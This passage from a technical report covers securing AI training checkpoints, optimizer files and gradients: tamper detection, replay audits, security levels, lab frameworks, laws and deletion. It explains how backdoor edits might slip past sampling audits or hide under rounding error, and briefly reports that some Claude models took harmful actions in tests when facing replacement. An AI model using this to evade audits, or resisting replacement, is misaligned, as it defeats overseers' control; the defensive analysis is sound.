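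The 32-bit master weights, which many optimizer files also contain, are a more serious target. At the next update, the training program rounds them to produce the new 16-bit working weights. An attacker who alters only the master weights therefore changes the model, and a lab that tests only the separate file of 16-bit weights before restarting would find nothing wrong.

Research on faulty hardware suggests that the loss curve is an unreliable way to detect corruption. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits while training two small models, without altering any stored files. Errors in the parts of attention that decide which tokens influence each other barely moved the loss at first, but did the most lasting damage. Errors elsewhere in the forward pass caused bigger jumps in the loss, but these faded. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports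 that on machines with real faults, the loss stayed similar to that of a healthy run while the weights drifted away from that run's weights.

### Hashes and signatures

The easiest defence is to compute a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint when saving it and check the hash before loading. Even a one-bit change to the file produces a different hash. The lab has to keep the hashes on a separate system, because an attacker who can overwrite both a checkpoint and its hash can make them match. It also has to record which training step each hash belongs to. Otherwise an attacker could substitute an older checkpoint, whose hash is still valid, and undo days of training. If a system assembles a checkpoint from layers saved at different times, the lab needs a hash for every piece and a protected list of the pieces that belong together.

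A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. The program that saves the checkpoint signs its hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a tool that signs model files of any format and size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). According to OpenSSF, users can sign with an ordinary key pair, with a self-signed certificate or through Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to an identity. Training runs save checkpoints automatically, so signing has to be automatic too. Google (2023) proposed building it into the functions that save and load models.

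A signature only proves that someone with the key signed those exact bytes. An intruder who controls the training job, or an insider who can use its key, can put a valid signature on an altered checkpoint. Keeping the key in separate hardware makes it harder to steal, but an intruder inside the job can still use that hardware to sign a bad file.

### Recording every transformation

Labs also change checkpoints for legitimate reasons. They merge pieces from many accelerators, convert formats, round weights to fewer bits and average several checkpoints into one. Each operation produces a new file with a new hash, so the original signature no longer applies. An attacker could tamper with a checkpoint during one of these operations and pass the change off as a conversion.

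A provenance record lists, for every operation, the hashes of the input files, the program and its settings, and the hash of the result. Google recommends SLSA, a specification for recording how software was built, and *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, works towards tamper-proof records for machine learning. If each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, changing an old entry invalidates all the later ones.

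Conversions and averages are easy to verify because another machine can repeat them in minutes or hours. Training takes far more compute to repeat than any other operation.

### Rerunning part of the training

An auditor can check a stretch of training by loading the checkpoint saved at its start, rerunning the training on the recorded data and comparing the result with the next saved checkpoint. This can catch tampering even when the altered checkpoint has a valid signature. The lab must keep earlier checkpoints for this, which takes storage.

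Repeating the whole run would double its cost, so auditors check random samples. If an attacker has altered $k$ pieces of the run and the auditor checks a fraction $\pi$ of all pieces, the chance of catching at least one is about

$$P \approx 1 - (1-\pi)^k$$

Checkpoint tampering tends to be hard to catch by sampling because a single edit at one moment is enough. An auditor who checks a random 1% of a checkpoint's pieces has a 63% chance of finding at least one altered piece if there are 100, but only a 1% chance if there is just one. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated the odds for a model with 8 billion weights, divided into blocks of four layers. If an attacker changes a tenth of the weights at one step, an auditor who checks half of all blocks has a 50% chance of catching it. With blocks of two layers, the chance rises to 75%.

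A continuous record of the run's state solves much of this problem. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a signed chain that contains short fingerprints of the weights, optimizer state and data at every step. The state after one step has to match the state before the next, so a change made between steps breaks the chain even if nobody reruns those steps. The system also replays a random 1% of the steps to catch false ones. For speed, its fingerprint of the weights covers only some of the directions in which they could change. In tests on a model with 100 million weights, it still detected every meaningful change that Liu and Sharma optimised to evade it. The fast version relies on the strong assumption that attackers can't alter or imitate a disguised program on their own machine.

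| System | Models in the cost tests | Added training time |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Language models with 8 and 14 billion weights | 11 to 36% |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% |
| OPEN-1B | 1.6 billion weights | About five times as long in total |

OPEN-1B is much slower because its replays have to match the original run exactly.

### Why a rerun rarely matches exactly

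Computers round after almost every addition, so the order of addition affects the result. In BF16, neighbouring values between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 plus 2 is 258. A GPU splits each large sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders.

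Training magnifies these differences because each step starts from the previous result. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), post-training runs with the same base model, random seed and division of work among GPUs had matching losses for two steps and different losses at the third. Deterministic settings can make training repeatable on one platform, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that exact agreement is generally not guaranteed across GPU designs or software versions. A lab with spare machines of the same type can therefore check its own runs more easily than an outside auditor can.

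An auditor can allow for rounding by accepting any result that is close enough. Jin and colleagues found that successful backdoor edits changed the weights by orders of magnitude more than rounding did, so a threshold can separate the two. Errors build up over longer replays, which shrinks the margin. Their overhead tests used stretches of up to 16 steps, while checkpoints saved every 30 minutes might be about 80 steps apart. When they checked a model's answers rather than its training, BF16 errors were large enough to hide malicious changes to its internal activity. The errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller with 32-bit numbers.

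*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) removes the differences instead. Its software fixes the order of every sum and calculates each random number from the seed and its position, so the result does not depend on the hardware. Anyone can replay a step of the run on one ordinary computer, such as an Apple laptop, and compare the results bit for bit. On the team's 48 GPUs, a step took about 22 seconds, versus about 4 with standard software. Hashing the state added another 6 seconds, which the team expects to nearly eliminate by moving the work onto the GPUs. A fivefold slowdown is far too much for a frontier run, though it may be acceptable for a small, high-stakes fine-tuning job.

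An exact replay of the training run shows that the declared data and program produced the checkpoint, but if an attacker has poisoned that data, the replay reproduces the backdoor too.

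## What security frameworks and laws require

Most rules for protecting AI models apply to weights. They therefore cover checkpoints, which contain the weights of a partly trained model, and any optimizer file that contains the 32-bit master weights. They usually don't explicitly cover gradients or the optimizer's running averages, although some of the required measures protect these anyway. Several of the rules also don't make clear when an unfinished model becomes important enough to protect.

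### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, each named for the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, untargeted mass attacks | Access limited to some employees, a log of who opened the weights |
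| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights kept only on servers, rules that apply to every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, insiders | A few central storage locations, interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in standard operations | Separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, except for production use |

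RAND says these lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

RAND's report defines weights as a model's learnable parameters. The definition does not require training to be finished, and model training is first on the report's list of five environments that need protection. The master weights in an optimizer file also fit the definition, but Adam's running averages and the gradients do not. A lab can still protect the averages and gradients under SL1, which requires access control for the codebase, the main data store, the weights and anything else the security team designates as sensitive.

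RAND's report leaves out models whose weights are not critical to secure. A lab might place a checkpoint from the first 1% of a run in this group, because it can do very little. But RAND also suggests that labs could apply the measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. Most intermediate checkpoints are in that position, because labs run their full safety tests on only a few of them.

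### Applying RAND's measures to a training run

Many of the SL3 and SL4 measures, such as the limits on copying, suit a finished model better than one that changes every few seconds. RAND calls it critical to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on that. At SL2, a lab may still have copies it has not tracked, as long as it either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, the weights sit in a few centrally managed locations, one of which can be for training. Only 20 people may copy the full weights, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

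A run that saves every 30 minutes writes 48 new sets of weights a day, too many for an executive to approve individually. However, one approval can cover a predetermined number of copies, so a lab could approve its checkpointing system once to save that many copies in specified locations. A researcher who wanted a checkpoint anywhere else would need separate approval.

SL3 also bars authorised users from reading the weights directly. RAND suggests three alternatives. In one, researchers would fine-tune a model through two restricted functions. The first takes input vectors and returns the final layer's outputs. The second takes the gradients for the final layer and returns the gradients for the inputs. Neither returns the gradients for the weights, which attacks such as DAGER use to recover training text.

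These functions can still reveal something about the weights. For a single linear layer $z = Wx$ with error signal $\delta$, the gradient for the input is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = W^{\top}\delta$$

Sending $\delta = (1, 0)$ to a layer with two outputs returns the first row of $W$, and sending $(0, 1)$ returns the second. In a deep model, the result mixes many layers and is much harder to untangle. The report limits this interface to trusted researchers. It also warns that an engineer who can run the model with any loss function can easily extract the weights, and being able to choose any $\delta$ is fairly close to having that access.

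Another option lets researchers run any code on the weights but limits how much data they can take out. RAND's example is a quota of 1 GB a month for each of at most 50 accounts. Rounded to 4 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up 500 GB, so smuggling it out would take almost 42 years for one dishonest researcher, or ten months for 50 working together.

The third alternative is a network with no outside connections, in a room that nobody can carry electronic storage into or out of. Up to 50 people could use it freely, and only this option would suit an engineer who needs to compare whole checkpoints. According to the report, many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying models' internals, satisfy none of the three.

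SL4 requires a hardware limit on how much data can leave the protected area across all outgoing connections. RAND's example is 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, this is 100 GB a year, or about 3 kilobytes per second.

| What leaves the protected area | Size | Time needed at 100 GB a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | Under 1 MB | A few minutes at most |
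| One sparse update in reinforcement learning | About 5 GB | 18 days |
| Compressed gradients of 3.8 million examples | 440 GB | 4.4 years |
| One full gradient | 2 to 4 TB | 20 to 40 years |
| One resumable checkpoint | 14 TB | 140 years |

The limit should arguably be even lower. A thief can round the weights to fewer bits, and part of a model may be enough to provide dangerous abilities, so RAND advises labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. This lowers the limit to 10 GB a year, and a single sparse update uses half of that.

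A lab that wants to meet SL4 therefore has to keep its checkpoint storage inside the protected area, along with the inference servers that receive updates during reinforcement learning. This is possible because the area can be an entire data centre, but the requirement rules out designs like Cursor's, in which updates pass through a storage bucket to clusters on two continents. The limit cannot protect settings files, so a lab would need RAND's insight security levels for those.

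RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and harm that work. For training artifacts, which view is right depends mostly on where the lab draws the boundary at which the limits apply.

Confidential computing, another SL4 measure, keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the processor. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it is important. As RAND describes it, the key that encrypts the weights never leaves the protected part, and the approved code may output only the model's answers. But saving a checkpoint means outputting the weights. If the lab encrypts the checkpoint with a key that exists on only one machine and that machine fails, nobody can read the file when the lab needs it to resume training. The lab would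 need a safe way to pass keys to replacement machines, which the measure does not include.

### The draft standard for SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what a lab would have to prepare years in advance to reach Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level. Their group, the SL5 Task Force, wants labs to have that option by 2028 or 2029. According to its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice does not reach SL5, and labs will probably automate AI research before they get there. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but, according to the acknowledgments, do not necessarily endorse all of it.

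The draft protects "covered models", frontier models that pass capability thresholds and that the organisation has designated as needing SL5. It does not mention checkpoints or optimizer states. A pretraining checkpoint may score poorly on the tests that define the thresholds, because models gain much of their skill with multi-step tasks in later stages of training. Under a strict reading, such a checkpoint could stay uncovered until the model is nearly finished. A lab can avoid this by designating the whole run in advance, based on the capabilities it expects the finished model to have.

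Thiergart and colleagues' list of protected assets is wider than RAND's. It also includes a model's inputs and outputs, as well as research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable capabilities. That should cover a secret optimizer or training recipe, and probably the logs and failed trial runs that show how the lab developed it.

The weights of covered models stay in "weight enclaves", which are isolated parts of a network that is itself cut off from the outside world. Every system with direct access to the weights must be inside one, including systems for training, fine-tuning and studying how the model works. Because training software has to read and write checkpoints and optimizer files, this requirement protects them too, even though it doesn't mention them.

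Working with checkpoints would become much slower. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside an enclave, so a researcher could not explore a checkpoint by typing commands. The lab has to test and sign all code before it runs there. If applied strictly, that rule should also exclude checkpoints in Python's pickle format, which can contain code.

Two of the hardware requirements would protect gradients and optimizer states:

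- Accelerators have to encrypt everything they send to each other. This includes the gradients that cross the network at every training step.
- Accelerators have to block the host computer from reading sensitive data in their memory, and encrypt that data before the host can receive it. An intruder who controlled the host could then no longer read an optimizer state that passes through the host's memory, as it does in Applied Compute's setup.

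Some training software saves accelerator memory by running the optimizer on the host's processor. That would no longer be possible, because the host would see only encrypted numbers. Current chips do not fully meet the requirements either. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on a protected area in the host's processor, and that chipmakers do not aim to defend against physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so labs have to ask for them long before they buy the chips.

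### Gradients on physical media

Each enclave has to be in a single building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Enclaves may not connect to each other directly over a network. If a transfer exceeds the limit, staff have to carry the data on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible. They speculate that some methods might still work, such as reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media.

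Ordinary pretraining would be impractical under this rule, because Kimi K2's 230,000 steps would take 630 years at one exchange per day. Reinforcement learning takes fewer and slower steps. In the Kimi K2 run that Jiang and colleagues cite, each step took nearly four hours, so a site could complete about six steps between exchanges. The sites would have to work independently during those steps, as in DiLoCo, and then combine their changes.

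A day's combined change to a trillion-weight model takes up 2 to 4 TB, which fits on a few drives. If a site sends the total change in its weights, the drives need the same protection as the weights, because a thief with the old weights could work out the new ones. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption and physical safeguards for these transfers, although they treat the gradient example only as a way to keep the sites synchronised.

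The data limit is based on the assumption that covered models are much larger than anything that has to leave the enclave. This is true of full checkpoints but not of settings, short logs or sparse updates. Where it is not true, the draft calls for other controls. The draft does not settle what the limit should be or whether long-distance links can ever be secure enough against the most capable states. Outside the enclaves, traffic between buildings has to pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that one supplier's mistake does not expose it.

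Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees (SenL-1) to custodians of the weights (SenL-5). The company repeats background checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must approve operations on the weights. Each organisation decides which commands this applies to, so a lab would have to specify whether loading an old checkpoint counts. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks can reliably keep out a foreign agent and suggest that governments may have to help.

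### What the AI companies promise

The largest US developers publish their own frameworks, which link stronger security to greater model capabilities. The table shows how four of them did this in 2025.

| Framework | What triggers stronger security | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 | Ability to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or to automate AI research | Excludes sophisticated insiders and states that target the company with novel attacks |
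| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | No class of attacker specified |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3 | A "critical capability level" in areas such as weapons, hacking or AI research | Roughly those of RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the ability |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework*, version 1.1 | "High" or "critical" risk of enabling a catastrophe | No class of attacker specified |

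All four are mainly concerned with theft of the model or its weights. They differ more on unfinished models.

Anthropic's 2025 policy was the most explicit. If the company had a model that needed stronger security than it had in place, it promised to compare any new model with that model during pretraining. If the new model became as capable, Anthropic would pause its training until the security was ready. This rule applies directly to checkpoints because the comparison happens during the training run.

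OpenAI's framework required safeguards for a model with "High" ability before deployment, and for one with "Critical" ability during development. A checkpoint of a "High" model could therefore sit in storage for weeks before safeguards were required, which is a weak point because it could be stolen in that time. Meta's framework called for limited access and protection against theft while a high-risk model was in development. For the most dangerous models, it required these measures only as far as they were technically feasible and commercially practicable.

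Google DeepMind's approach is the easiest to compare with RAND's. Google DeepMind recommended protection in line with SL2 for most of the dangerous abilities, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These levels also depend on tests of the model's abilities, so a lab that relies only on test results could wait too long to protect a late base checkpoint.

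Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now describes its safeguards in regular risk reports. Companies can change voluntary promises like these whenever they choose, but laws now also apply in Europe and some US states.

### The EU's rules on unreleased parameters

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models and for the physical infrastructure they run on. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

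The Code lists measures for "unreleased model parameters". Signatories have to keep account of every copy, for example in a register of all the devices and locations that store parameters. The register would have to include the forgotten research folder that RAND is concerned about. Signatories also have to prevent copying to unmanaged devices and encrypt parameters in storage and in transit. Software may decrypt parameters only for legitimate use and only into temporary memory, so a training system that keeps unencrypted checkpoints on local drives to speed up restarts breaks this rule.

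Of these texts, the Code most clearly covers unfinished models, because its security commitment applies throughout the model's lifecycle. In guidelines published the same month, the European Commission explained that the lifecycle begins when the large pretraining run starts, and that later development by the same company is part of the same model. The protection lasts until the company publishes the parameters or securely deletes them, so an archived checkpoint stays covered unless the company releases those particular weights.

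Two exceptions might free a company from having to protect some checkpoints. First, the commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. An early checkpoint would easily qualify if it counted as a separate model, but under the Commission's guidelines it is more likely to count as part of the finished model and so would remain covered. Second, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that trains a model purely for its own research could argue that the Act never requires it to protect the checkpoints.

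The Code lets each company choose which attackers to defend against, but they must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. This is close to RAND's SL3. Parameters do not include gradients or running averages. The Act's introductory recitals mention algorithms and datasets alongside weights as things worth securing, but recitals only help to interpret the law and do not create duties.

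Data protection law is more likely to apply to gradients. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about identifiable people in any form. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it. By the same reasoning, stored gradients from a hospital's fine-tuning job are probably personal data, because published attacks can recover text from the gradients of small batches. The hospital would then need a lawful reason to keep them and have to protect them as personal data. The Swedish regulator applied similar reasoning to the weights that healthcare providers shared in the heart-failure project.

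### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training" and that helps turn inputs into outputs. Master weights meet this definition, but gradients and Adam's averages do not, because the model does not use them to turn inputs into outputs.

The law requires AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by anyone inside or outside the company. This covers tampering as well as theft, a wider scope than RAND's. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company with modest safeguards complies if it describes them honestly and applies them.

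SB 53 is less clear about unfinished models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. If a company plans a run of $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, its checkpoints cross the threshold only at the halfway point, when 92% of the drop in loss has already happened according to the earlier estimate. The company, however, counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training with the intention of crossing the threshold. A court might read the definition of a frontier model the same way, but the wording does not settle whether it covers earlier checkpoints.

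The threshold may also be too high to cover some important models. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about a third below it. This law doesn't protect the final weights or checkpoints of a model that never crosses the threshold, however capable the model is.

Companies must report serious incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence agency stole a late checkpoint, the lab would normally have no duty under this rule to report it.

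New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required companies to protect against "sophisticated actors" and to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the theft clearly raised the risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that bring it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The amended law also relies on the idea of a frontier model, so it raises the same doubts about unfinished models.

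### NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that government agencies must use and many companies adopt. The SL5 draft is an overlay, an adaptation of the catalogue to one kind of system. Companies that already use the catalogue can therefore adopt the draft more easily.

In August 2025 NIST proposed five overlays for AI, four for organisations that use or adapt AI systems and one for AI developers. Only the developers' overlay is likely to matter much for training artifacts, since users of a finished model never see its gradients or optimizer states.

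NIST's existing guidance for developers, SP 800-218A of 2024, suggests what that overlay might contain. It recommends that developers protect all model weights and configuration parameter data from unauthorised access and modification, and makes a similar recommendation for training data. "All model weights" includes checkpoints, and configuration data probably includes the settings of a training run. Unlike SB 53, the guidance has no computing threshold, so it also covers small trial models. It does not list stored gradients, although a developer could reasonably treat them as training data. The guidance is voluntary and does not set different levels of protection for different attackers.

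### How OpenAI and Anthropic rate

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, but Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both below level 3. Mehta's rating matches what Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper, which was that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

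Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a serious limitation, because an outsider can hardly check how many people are allowed to copy the weights or whether the lab tracks every checkpoint. The missing information could have made the rating too high or too low. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions.

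Anthropic's own documents support a similar rating. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It placed sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws, outside the scope of its current safeguards. SL3 does not require a defence against such state attackers, but RAND makes protection against insiders a key goal of that level, so Anthropic's account implies that it falls short of part of SL3. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the standard it has in mind and that it is investing heavily to reach that standard.

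Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between the labs' warnings about AI and their spending on cybersecurity. She thinks the labs could do much more and that governments should require them to.

Faisal's account of the reviews discusses weights in general, without mentioning checkpoints or optimizer files. But a company's weights can be rated no higher than their least protected useful copy. Researchers and engineers work with checkpoints every day, so weak protection against insiders is likely to be a more serious problem for checkpoints than for the deployed model.

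## Keeping, deleting and giving access to training artifacts

Deleting a training artifact is the simplest way to protect it from theft. But checkpoints and logs stay useful long after the training run, and sometimes a court or regulator requires a lab to keep them. A lab therefore has to decide how long to keep each kind of file, how to make sure deleted files can't be recovered, and who may use the files it keeps.

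### Reasons to keep artifacts

Crash recovery needs only recent checkpoints. In the large reinforcement learning run that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, about 16% of failures hit the machines that update the weights, and each one forced the whole job to restart from the previous checkpoint. The run saved a checkpoint every two steps, so it never had to repeat more than two. But rolling back after a loss spike can require older checkpoints. The K2 team rolled back 40 times while pretraining its largest model, which was possible only because it had kept the earlier checkpoints.

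Researchers use old checkpoints to find out when a model gained an ability or an unwanted behavior. *K2-Horizon* released 380 checkpoints from every training stage of its six models, along with logs of 58 runs. It reports that extensive training on long tasks made its small models prone to repetitive loops, and describes a short training stage added to correct this. Other researchers can test the checkpoints in sequence to find when the loops began. If each checkpoint is as large as its model's final weights, all 380 take up about 64 TB.

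Old files also help engineers investigate failures. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning, drew 22 of its findings from existing checkpoints and logs, without any new training runs. Engineers need the same kind of files to find out why a model began to misbehave after an update. Repeating the run instead costs far more and rarely produces exactly the same weights.

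Outside auditors need the files too. Banaei and colleagues could measure what OLMo 2 retained from training because its developers had published the original run, including the data and its order. Auditors who rerun part of a model's training to check how it was trained also need the checkpoints from the start and end of that part.

A lawsuit or an investigation can oblige a company to preserve files it would otherwise delete. Lawyers call this a legal hold. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, allows for this even when it orders deletion. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, required it to destroy certain face-recognition models but let it keep anything it needed to preserve as evidence. Everalbum had to describe in a sworn statement what it kept, and confirm the destruction within 30 days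 of the obligation to preserve it ending.

Some companies also want to preserve finished models indefinitely. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was safety, because some Claude models took harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic also wanted to keep past models available for research and for users who value them. Its most speculative reason was that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

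Anthropic's promise to preserve its models covers only finished ones, so it can still delete intermediate checkpoints. The promise also creates a permanent archive that someone has to guard. However, nobody needs quick access to a retired model, so a company can keep it encrypted and offline.

### Reasons to delete them

Every separate place where a lab keeps a model gives thieves another chance. If each place has a probability $p$ of leaking in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak from $n$ places is

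$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each place independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of 100 places leaks is 9.5%. A hundred checkpoints in one well-guarded store are much safer than this, because they share the same defences. The estimate fits copies scattered across research folders better.

Privacy law gives labs another reason to delete training artifacts. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may not keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out how national regulators should apply the GDPR to AI models. The Board considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that is not possible,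 the whole dataset, the model, or both. Erasing the model has to be proportionate, and regulators can consider the risk to the people concerned, the amount of data, the cost, and whether retraining would solve the problem.

US regulators have gone further in some cases and ordered companies to delete models. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces these orders to the FTC's 2019 case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The FTC's usual wording covers anything that originated "in whole or in part" from the improper data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, because it requires a company to destroy a model however little the data contributed. A single 500-token record would make up about three parts in 100 billion of Kimi K2's pretraining data. Wilf-Townsend wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, what harm deletion would do and whether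 a milder remedy would work. No court had ruled on the question when the article was written.

The FTC may now be losing interest in such orders. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people see them as "the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remain on the table. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion. OkCupid had given user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, in 2014. Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing but deleted the photos and the models trained on them anyway, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

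Private lawsuits can also lead to the same remedy. US copyright law explicitly allows courts to order the destruction of infringing material, as the online law journal Jotwell notes in its review of Wilf-Townsend's article. Whether a model counts as an infringing copy of its training data is still disputed.

### Whether deletion duties reach checkpoints

None of these texts mentions intermediate checkpoints, but most probably cover them. The EDPB's definition of "AI model" includes models intended for further training, so it applies to checkpoints trained on personal data. A company can't assume that its checkpoints are anonymous just because its finished model is, because a checkpoint saved soon after the model trained on a document can carry a much stronger trace of that document than the finished model does.

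The Everalbum order covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using the biometric data. This wording includes a checkpoint saved after the model first trained on that data, and an optimizer file with master weights. It less clearly includes the optimizer's running averages. The order separately required Everalbum to delete "face embeddings", which it defines broadly enough to include any numeric vector derived from an image of a person's face. A gradient computed from one user's photo arguably meets that definition.

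The FTC's *Decision and Order* against the location-data company X-Mode is clearer. It defines "data product" as any model, algorithm or derived data that the company developed even partly from location data collected without consent. Stored gradients and optimizer averages would count as derived data under this wording.

Checkpoints saved before the model saw the disputed data fall outside these definitions, so a company facing a deletion order can delete everything produced after the last clean checkpoint and continue training from there. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, discusses checkpoints among the technical methods that could reduce the risk from deletion orders.

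This rarely helps with pretraining, because labs shuffle their data. If $k$ disputed records are scattered at random through a run, the first one appears on average after a fraction

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

of the run. With 99 records, that is 1% of the way through, and almost every useful checkpoint comes later. Rolling back works much better if the data entered in a separate stage. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model on patient records can delete its fine-tuned versions and return to the public one without losing anything else.

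### How deletion works and how it can fail

Deleting a file normally removes its entry from the storage system's index and leaves the data in place until new data overwrites it. Many storage systems also keep older versions of files for a while so users can undo mistakes.

A large checkpoint is rarely one file. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes sharded saving, in which every process in a run writes its own piece, or shard. *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (2025) gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model whose 329 GiB checkpoints combined data from 384 GPUs in 48 machines. A cleanup program has to find every copy of every shard. A single forgotten shard can't run as a model, but if it holds the optimizer's averages for the embedding table of a fine-tuning job, a thief may be able to list the tokens in the customer's data.

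Storage systems designed for speed create extra copies of checkpoints. *What Broke & Why* recommends writing checkpoints to a local drive first and copying them to network storage in the background, because a 152 GB model took about 50 minutes to move over the network. It also warns that if the network drive is not properly connected, the files silently end up on the container's local disk. A cleanup program that searches only the network drive would miss them.

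Encryption makes it possible to delete all the copies at once, without finding them:

1. When the training program saves a checkpoint, it creates a random key for that checkpoint and encrypts every shard before writing it.
2. A separate key server stores the key. Mirrors and backups receive only encrypted shards.
3. To delete the checkpoint, the lab destroys the key on the server and in the server's own backups.

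Destroying a 256-bit (32-byte) key makes all 14 TB of an encrypted checkpoint unreadable, wherever it is stored. The lab can reuse the storage later. Each checkpoint needs its own key, or the lab can't delete one without losing others. For customer fine-tuning, separate keys for each customer also let the lab delete everything from one job.

Destroying a checkpoint's encryption key doesn't make the checkpoint unrecoverable if anyone has saved an unencrypted copy, or if an old backup of the key server still contains the key. It also doesn't remove files derived from the checkpoint, such as averages of several checkpoints or versions with fewer bits per weight. A provenance record like those used to detect tampering can help a lab find these files if they were made on systems the record covers.

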